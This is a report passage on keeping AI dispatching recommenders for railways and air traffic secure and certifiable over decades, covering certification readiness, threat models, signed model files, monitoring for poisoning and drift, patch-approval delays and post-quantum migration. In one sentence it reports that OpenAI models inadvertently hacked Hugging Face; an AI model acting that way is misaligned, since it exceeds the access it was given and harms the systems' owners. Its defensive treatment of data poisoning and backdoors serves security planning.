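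That feedback supports the idea more than it supports the method's results. Lanzi and colleagues expect HUCAN to reduce duplicated work and redesigns and to speed up approval, but they don't report a system that gained approval faster because its developers used it. They say the framework still needs trials on several applications.

The largest gap is in learning assurance, for which HUCAN's toolbox has no methods. The team points to work by EASA and others, and it found no direct counterpart to learning assurance in SESAR's framework. The comparison covered EASA's objectives but not its detailed certification specifications. Lanzi and colleagues call the resulting guidelines preliminary.

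Reinforcement learning is even harder to certify. Lanzi and colleagues warn against applying assurance methods designed for supervised learning to agents whose behaviour emerges during training, and call for dedicated methods. EASA's proposed third issue covers reinforcement learning, so HUCAN's comparison will need an update if EASA adopts that issue. For now, a team with a learned dispatching agent could use HUCAN to organise its questions but would have to find many of the answers elsewhere.

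### Certification readiness and early contracts

A single maturity rating may not show how far a prototype is from approval. The European aviation research programme Clean Sky introduced certification readiness levels to track progress towards approval separately, along with manufacturing readiness levels. A flow recommender might reach technology readiness level (TRL) 5 or 6 after good results in realistic tests, but its certification readiness could still be low if nobody had agreed with an authority on what evidence to collect.

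Reporting certification readiness alongside the technology readiness level (TRL) would help a railway or air traffic organisation decide whether to pay for the next stage. Many people could mistake "TRL 6" for a sign that the tool is two-thirds of the way into service. If the developer also reported low certification readiness, a buyer would know to ask what evidence is missing and who would pay for it.

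Aviation developers can also talk to EASA before they apply for approval, through Innovation Partnership Contracts and Pre-Application Services Contracts. These let a developer identify regulatory problems early and work on them while developing the technology. Lanzi and colleagues consider it risky to take a technology from TRL 2 to TRL 6 before speaking to regulators, because the developer may then find that the design conflicts with existing rules.

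An early contract provides advice, not approval, and that advice can become outdated while EASA is still writing its rules for AI. Such a contract is probably more worthwhile for a company planning a product than for a university team testing a new training method. A small team could get some of the same benefit by asking an assessor or the operator's security staff to comment on its plans, much as safe.trAIn included testing and standards organisations in its work.

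### What a small project could afford

A written threat model is probably the best place to start, because it also makes the experiment easier to interpret. For a dispatching agent in Flatland, it could fit on a page. For example, the attacker can add up to five minutes to the reported delay of any train on one line, but can't change train priorities or the model file. The attacker knows the timetable but not the model's weights, and wants to hold up freight traffic. Readers would then know that the tests provide no evidence about a 20-minute false delay or an intruder inside the control centre.

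Projects can use ALTAI's questions about poisoned data, misleading inputs and attempts to extract a model as a simple check for omissions. The UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* is intended for small firms, charities and independent developers as well as large companies with security departments. Some of the work may become easier to automate. CORDIS describes a research project, CertifAI, whose tools match threats with countermeasures and find links between the requirements of different cybersecurity standards.

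The project should also list the assumptions it hasn't tested and who could test them. In the Flatland example, the railway's network staff could check whether delay reports are authenticated, and its security team could try to replace the model file. Each assumption should be specific enough for the next team to check, such as "we assume that only two administrators can replace the model" rather than "we assume normal IT security."

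Versioned data and models let someone reconstruct what the project did. For every published result, the team would keep the training data, settings, simulator version and finished model, along with a digital fingerprint of each file. Borg and colleagues name the existing tools DVC, for tracking versions of data, and CML, for tracking experiments. A reinforcement learning agent generates much of its data during training, so the team might store the simulator version and the starting numbers for its random choices instead of every simulated journey. Rerunning the training on different hardware could still give a different result, which is a good reason to keep the finished model too.

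If someone found in 2029 that a Flatland add-on had contained malicious code, these records would show which agents had trained with it.

None of this needs a large budget. If a researcher's time costs €10,000 a month, two months would take about 2 per cent of a budget the size of SEC-AIRSPACE's. This covers writing and record-keeping, but not a penetration test or a formal assessment, which could cost far more.

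The records also need a named owner after the grant ends. International guidelines from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023) prioritise developers taking ownership of security outcomes for their customers. In a research project, the owner should be an organisation, since a doctoral student named on the code may have left by the time someone reports a flaw. The organisation would receive vulnerability reports, decide whether to withdraw a model, and pass the records to anyone who wanted to develop it further. If no partner will take on this role, the project can publish the date support ends, so that a railway interested in the software knows it would have to find its own maintainer.

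## What keeping a recommender secure for decades would require

Railway and air traffic equipment often stays in service for 25 years or more, but the models and software inside a recommender can change every few months. A railway that retrained its recommender every three months for 30 years would use 120 models, and the first approval would cover only one of them. Staff would have to protect, check and eventually retire the others while attackers developed new methods.

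### How long transport systems last

Railways regard 40 years as a normal life for trains and signalling, while many people expect electronics to last five to ten, according to Rail Engineer's *Obsolescence management*. An article in Global Railway Review gives 25 to 30 years for trackside equipment.

Railway equipment installed as a stopgap can stay in use for decades. British railways installed the Train Protection and Warning System, which brakes trains that pass a red signal, as an interim measure until 2009. According to the Office of Rail and Road's *Command, Control and Signalling* (2025), it will stay in use for many more years, although some of the equipment may be near the end of its design life. The regulator also considers GSM-R, the railways' digital radio network, obsolete.

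The FAA reviewed its 138 air traffic systems and rated 105 of them unsustainable or potentially unsustainable, according to *Air Traffic Control*, Krause's (2025) testimony for GAO. Of those, 73 were more than 20 years old, 40 were more than 30, and six were more than 60. GAO found 17 systems especially concerning. As of May 2024, the FAA did not expect to finish modernising 13 of them for at least six years, and it had no investment under way for the other four.

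Congress has since approved $12.5 billion for modernisation, which may have shortened some of those schedules. But FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told the House that the agency needed another $20 billion, according to the Washington Examiner's *FAA says air traffic control overhaul needs additional $20 billion* (2026).

Operators would probably replace a recommender's own computers more often than they replace a radar, but the recommender would still have to exchange data with the old equipment around it. Staff may also depend on it long after its supplier stops supporting it. The FAA's contract for SMART lasts 12 years, which is less time than those 73 systems have already been in use.

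### The maintenance cycle

The most relevant official advice is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the agency wrote with eight partners. Its examples include tools that recommend actions to operators, so it suits a dispatching assistant. It is voluntary, and its four life-cycle stages end with operation and maintenance, leaving out retirement. The British government's 2025 code of practice for AI security covers retirement with a principle on disposing of data and models.

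CISA wants operators to agree with their suppliers on who does what. For a dispatching recommender, a sensible division of the work might be:

| Procedure | Who does it | What triggers it | Who asks for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Operator's security team, using suppliers' lists | Installation and every later change | CISA |
| Access control and signed model files | Operator's administrators; the developer signs | Staff changes, every new model | CISA for access; NSA-led guidance for signatures |
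| Monitoring | Control room staff and security analysts | Runs all the time | CISA |
| Logging | Operator's IT staff | Every recommendation | CISA |
| Incident reporting | Operator or manufacturer | A serious incident or an exploited flaw | EU law |
| Patching | Supplier writes the fix, operator installs it | A newly discovered flaw | CISA |
| Retraining | Developer | A new timetable, worse performance | CISA |
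| Re-approval | Operator's safety manager, plus an authority where the rules require it | A change to the model, its data or its purpose | British code, which asks for new security tests after major updates |
| Rollback | Operator's IT staff | A failed update, suspected tampering | CISA |
| Fallback drills | Control room managers | Fixed dates and major changes | CISA, which wants staff to keep their manual skills |
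| Planning for supplier failure | Purchasing staff and lawyers | The first contract, then a bankruptcy, takeover or end of support | CISA, in part |
| Retirement | Operator and developer | The end of use, or a flaw nobody can fix | British code |

An inventory should list every data feed, model version and software library, along with whatever depends on the recommender's output. CISA advises operators to request a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a program. When someone finds malicious code in a library, the operator can look up which control rooms use that library without having to ask each supplier.

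To sign a model file, the developer calculates its digital fingerprint and signs that with a secret key. The control room's computer checks the signature with a matching public key before it loads the model. An intruder who replaces the file can't produce a valid signature without the secret key. The NSA and its partners recommended digital signatures for AI training data in 2025, and the same method works for models. Like the fingerprint, a signature doesn't protect against a backdoor in the approved model.

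### Telling an attack from ordinary drift

A model's advice can get worse without any attack, because traffic changes. Engineers call this drift, and common causes include new timetables, new trains and long construction projects. CISA recommends that operators monitor for both drift and manipulation, and compare the number of false alarms with the number of real ones.

Suppose a monitor checks 1,000 recommendations a day and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the normal ones. Staff get about ten false alarms a day, or 3,650 a year. If an attacker corrupts 20 recommendations on one day of the year and the monitor catches 18, only about one in 200 of the year's alarms is real, so staff who investigated each alarm separately would soon give up.

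Counting the alarms works better, because the attack would produce about 28 a day instead of ten. But a storm might also raise the count, since unusual traffic leads to unusual recommendations.

Staff can narrow down the cause by running stored inputs through a clean copy of the approved model. If the answers differ from those in the log, the software has probably been changed. If they match, staff can compare the suspicious feed with an independent source where one exists, such as using track detectors to check satellite positions. If the feed is correct, the traffic itself has probably changed and the model may need retraining.

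All of this depends on good logs. For each recommendation, the operator needs to record the inputs, the output, the time, the model version and what the dispatcher did. CISA also wants the AI system to have its own identity in the log, so that investigators can distinguish its actions from a person's. Storage is a minor cost, since one megabyte a minute comes to about 526 gigabytes a year. It is harder to keep the logs where an intruder who controls the recommender can't edit them.

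### Reporting, retraining and recovery

The EU's NIS2 directive requires railways and air traffic organisations to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours and a final report usually within a month. Since September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, with the same 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines.

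These duties suit a ransomware attack better than an attack that makes the system's advice slightly worse. An attack that delayed a few trains a day by two minutes might never count as significant. CISA would like suppliers to tell customers whenever they find signs that an AI product can give improper advice, but an operator would have to write that requirement into the contract.

CISA also recommends updating models with new operational data and testing them in simulation before use. Each retraining gives attackers a chance to poison the data. A developer could therefore leave out the most recent 60 days of traffic records, which would allow time to find and remove false data before the model trains on it. However, the model would take longer to learn a new timetable.

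CISA wants operators to define a known good state that they can roll back to using a backup. But last year's model may not reflect this year's timetable, even if nobody has tampered with it. Restoring old software also brings back any flaws that the supplier has since fixed. If the poisoning began before the backup, the restored model is corrupted too, so an operator needs several old versions and a record of the data used to train each.

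CISA advises operators to set thresholds for returning to a system without AI. Operators could practice this in drills by switching the recommender off, first during a quiet shift and later during a busy one. The drills should also include a shift in which the recommender seems to work normally but some of its data is false, so that staff can practice deciding when to stop trusting it.

British experience suggests that managers should also check workload. The Office of Rail and Road notes that when signalling equipment fails, staff rely on procedures and good communication, with few engineering controls to catch mistakes. It also found cases where merging workstations had left a signaller with an unmanageable workload. A drill would show whether the staff who remain after a recommender is introduced can do the job without it.

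If the supplier goes out of business, an operator with only the finished model can keep running it but can't retrain it properly. The contract could require the supplier to deposit the source code, training data and settings with a third party, who would release them if the supplier went bankrupt. A tool that runs only in the cloud might stop working as soon as the supplier closes. CISA suggests asking whether a product can run on the operator's premises without a constant connection to the supplier.

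Retiring a recommender means closing its accounts and data links as well as switching it off, since a forgotten link can still let an intruder in. The operator should delete sensitive data but keep the logs and a protected copy of the model, because someone may discover years later that the model was corrupted, and its successor may have been trained on the same records.

### Why patching conflicts with approval

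Fixing a security flaw changes a system that has already been approved, so the fix needs approval too. Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a dispatching tool. The supplier needs 10 days to write a fix. Approval then takes 5 days if the railway can check the fix itself, or 90 if an outside assessor has to review it. The railway can install the fix in the next maintenance slot, 14 days after approval.

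| | Railway's own check | Outside assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the fix | 10 days | 10 days |
| Re-approval | 5 days | 90 days |
| Waiting for maintenance | 14 days | 14 days |
| **Time the known flaw stays open** | **29 days** | **114 days** |
| Six flaws, one after another | 174 days | 684 days |

The last figure is longer than a year. A railway that dealt with the flaws one at a time could finish three in the first year and would begin the second with three still waiting. If it worked on them at the same time, it would have nearly two known flaws open on average.

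The numbers are invented, but the slower case is plausible for safety equipment. According to Global Railway Review, systems at the two highest safety integrity levels need re-certification after software changes, which takes months. A metro that runs 20 hours a day also can't take its interlocking offline to fix a flaw. A recommender without a safety function should usually be closer to the 29-day case, because it gets less outside scrutiny, which at least allows faster repairs.

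Assessing several fixes together saves work but adds waiting. If an outside assessment starts every 90 days, a finished fix waits 45 days on average for the next one, and the flaw stays open for about 159 days.

Skipping the assessment is also risky. The Office of Rail and Road reports incidents in which testing and commissioning missed software errors, and a rushed fix would get even less testing. A railway could instead switch the recommender off until the fix is ready, which it could hardly do with an interlocking. If the tool saves 100 minutes of delay a day, 114 days without it would add 11,400 minutes of delay. Switching it off would be worthwhile only if the railway expected an attack to do more harm than that delay.

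### How AI changes the speed of attacks

The faster attackers can exploit a flaw, the longer a slow repair leaves a railway exposed. If attackers need 60 days to exploit a flaw after it becomes known, a railway that fixes it in 29 days is never exposed, while one that takes 114 days is exposed for 54. If AI cuts the attackers' time to two days, the first railway is exposed for 27 days and the second for 112.

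AI can help the supplier too, but only with part of the delay. If the supplier writes the fix in one day instead of 10, the flaw still stays open for 20 or 105 days, because a faster fix doesn't shorten the assessor's review or bring the maintenance slot forward.

Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in April 2026 that advanced AI was already helping people find and exploit existing flaws at scale. ITPro's *A 'perfect storm'* reports that he also blamed insecure products, slow patching and old systems that organisations had failed to replace. Railways and air traffic organisations have many old systems, so they have reason to take the warning seriously.

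Forecasts differ on how soon the worst attacks will come. Intelligence agencies said in a joint statement in June 2026 that "the timeline is not years, it is months", according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies also warned that organisations had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some of these companies have a commercial interest in the warning because they sell AI and security services. In November, the NCSC warned of AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years.

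Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in December that Britain had suffered more cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months, according to LBC's *UK public transport network 'at risk'*. The remarks LBC quotes don't include a count of the attacks or the share that involved AI, so they are weak evidence about the cause.

In July 2026, OpenAI models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for developers to download (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A deliberate intruder at such a company might be able to replace models that many developers use. A recommender supplier that had recorded the fingerprint of each model it downloaded could at least check whether its own copies had changed.

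AI also helps defenders find old flaws before attackers do, which should make systems safer in the long run but creates more repair work in the short run. If AI raised the number of flaws found each year from six to 24, a railway that took 114 days to fix each one would have an average of seven or eight unfixed at any time.

### Approving changes in advance

The operator and the authority can shorten the wait by agreeing beforehand on a plan that lists which changes need no new approval. The US Food and Drug Administration already accepts such plans for AI in medical devices. A railway's plan might allow retraining on new traffic records, but not adding data feeds or covering a larger area. Each new model would have to keep total delay within 1 per cent of the previous model's on a fixed set of tests, and do no worse under a set of simulated attacks.

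Small permitted changes can add up. If each of 20 updates made delays 1 per cent worse, delays would be 22 per cent worse under the last model than under the first. The plan should therefore also compare each model with the one the authority originally approved. That comparison becomes less useful as the timetable changes, so the parties would need to renew the baseline periodically. The tests would be unlikely to reveal a backdoor.

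CERTIFAI, an EU-funded project that ran from September 2023 to August 2026, set out to replace traditional certification with continuous, partial re-certification. Simula's *CERTIFAI* argues that the traditional process is an expensive one-time exercise that doesn't suit frequently updated products. The partners included Hitachi Rail's Austrian company, and the planned trials included rail systems.

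DNV's *CertifAI* describes planned tools that keep a list of a product's components, look for threats to them, and build a security argument from claims, evidence and reasons. In principle, an assessor could then recheck only the claims that an update affects. For example, a new program for loading models would affect the claim that nobody can replace a model unnoticed, but a new font on the dispatcher's screen would not. If this cut the outside assessment from 90 days to 15, the flaw in the earlier example would stay open for 39 days instead of 114.

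These are the project's aims, and neither partner's account includes a measured saving. The approach also suits ordinary software better than learned models, because retraining a model may weaken the evidence for every claim about its behaviour at once.

DNV, which certifies products itself, thinks more research is needed on cases where developers use AI to produce evidence and auditors use AI to check it. Two similar models might overlook the same flaw. An attacker who could falsify the test results might get a corrupted model approved automatically, so human auditors would still need to repeat some tests on their own equipment.

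### Replacing cryptography in old networks

Cryptography is the current test of whether operators can maintain long-lived systems. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. The weaknesses don't affect the US post-quantum standards, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. They now plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

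Three days earlier, the NSA had urged operators of US national security systems to speed up the same move. In a separate statement, the NSA and two other US bodies said recent AI advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. The NCSC also urged speed, but advised a "measured approach" for most systems.

| Who | Target for moving to post-quantum cryptography |
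|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | First half of 2027 |
| US federal agencies | 2030, brought forward from 2035 |
| EU critical infrastructure | 2030 at the latest |
| British organisations | Plan by 2028, most urgent work by 2031, everything by 2035 |

The American date comes from The Free Press Journal's *NSA Urges Faster Shift To Post-Quantum Cryptography Amid AI-Driven Encryption Concerns*, the European one from Mondaq's *Preparing For Post-quantum Encryption*, and the British ones from NCSC's *Cyber chiefs unveil new roadmap for post-quantum cryptography migration*. The British timetable covers industrial control systems as well as office computers. The FAA may find the American date hard to meet, because in 2024 it did not expect to modernise some of its most worrying systems until 2030 or later.

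Much of the public discussion is about spies who could record encrypted data now and decrypt it later. That matters more for network diagrams, which CISA considers valuable to attackers for a long time, than for yesterday's train positions. For a recommender, forged signatures are the greater danger. An attacker who could forge them might send false data that passes authentication or install a corrupted model as a genuine update.

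iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration* lists the NSA's steps for the migration. An organisation first inventories where it uses cryptography. It then sets up new certificate authorities, which vouch for digital identities, and reissues certificates. It also has to sign its software again with the new algorithms. A railway should do the same for its archive of old models, because the old signatures will no longer prove that a model is genuine once attackers can forge them.

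A recommender on modern computers is probably one of the easier systems to convert to post-quantum cryptography, but the equipment that supplies its data is harder. Some devices have the key for checking updates built into their hardware. The NSA warned that the algorithms used for these checks "may be difficult to update throughout a device's operational lifetime", according to The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026). The operator may then have to replace the device. Until the operator can do so, the NSA advises isolating and monitoring equipment that can't be upgraded.

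Slow connections are another obstacle. A common older type of signature is 64 bytes long, but the strongest version of the new US standard is 4,627. Over an old railway radio link carrying 9,600 bits a second, the new signature alone would take nearly four seconds to send, compared with about a twentieth of a second for the old one. Even the smallest version would take two seconds. Equipment may need to send signatures only when it opens a connection, but a train that often loses its connection would face this delay each time it reconnects.

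European railways are adding modern protection at the same time. Europe's Rail's *Migration Guideline* (2026) refers to a specification that puts TLS, the protocol that secures most web traffic, beneath the European Train Control System. Railways that install TLS now could ask for post-quantum algorithms from the start and avoid converting again later.

Air traffic has a similar problem with System Wide Information Management, the kind of data service SMART's maker relies on. *Migrating Time and Security-Critical PKIs to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, by Karinsalo, Nikula and Lehtonen, lists the limits on changing its certificates: delay, bandwidth, compatibility, long equipment lives and regulation. If one organisation switches to new certificates before its partners, both sides may have to support the old and new ones for years, which leaves the weaker method available to attackers.

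The new algorithms may not last either. In July 2026, Anthropic's researchers used AI to weaken HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method (*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). On 30 November, the company published a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two of the adopted US standards. Outside experts consider it far from practical and still recommend migrating. A US official confirmed that the secret findings that prompted the NSA's warning are a separate matter (Hindustan Times, *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*).

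Operators therefore need equipment whose cryptographic algorithms they can replace more than once. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that the NSA wants buyers to insist on enough processing power and memory for future algorithms. Trackside equipment that a railway buys in 2027 and keeps for 30 years will run until 2057, 22 years after the last date in the British plan.
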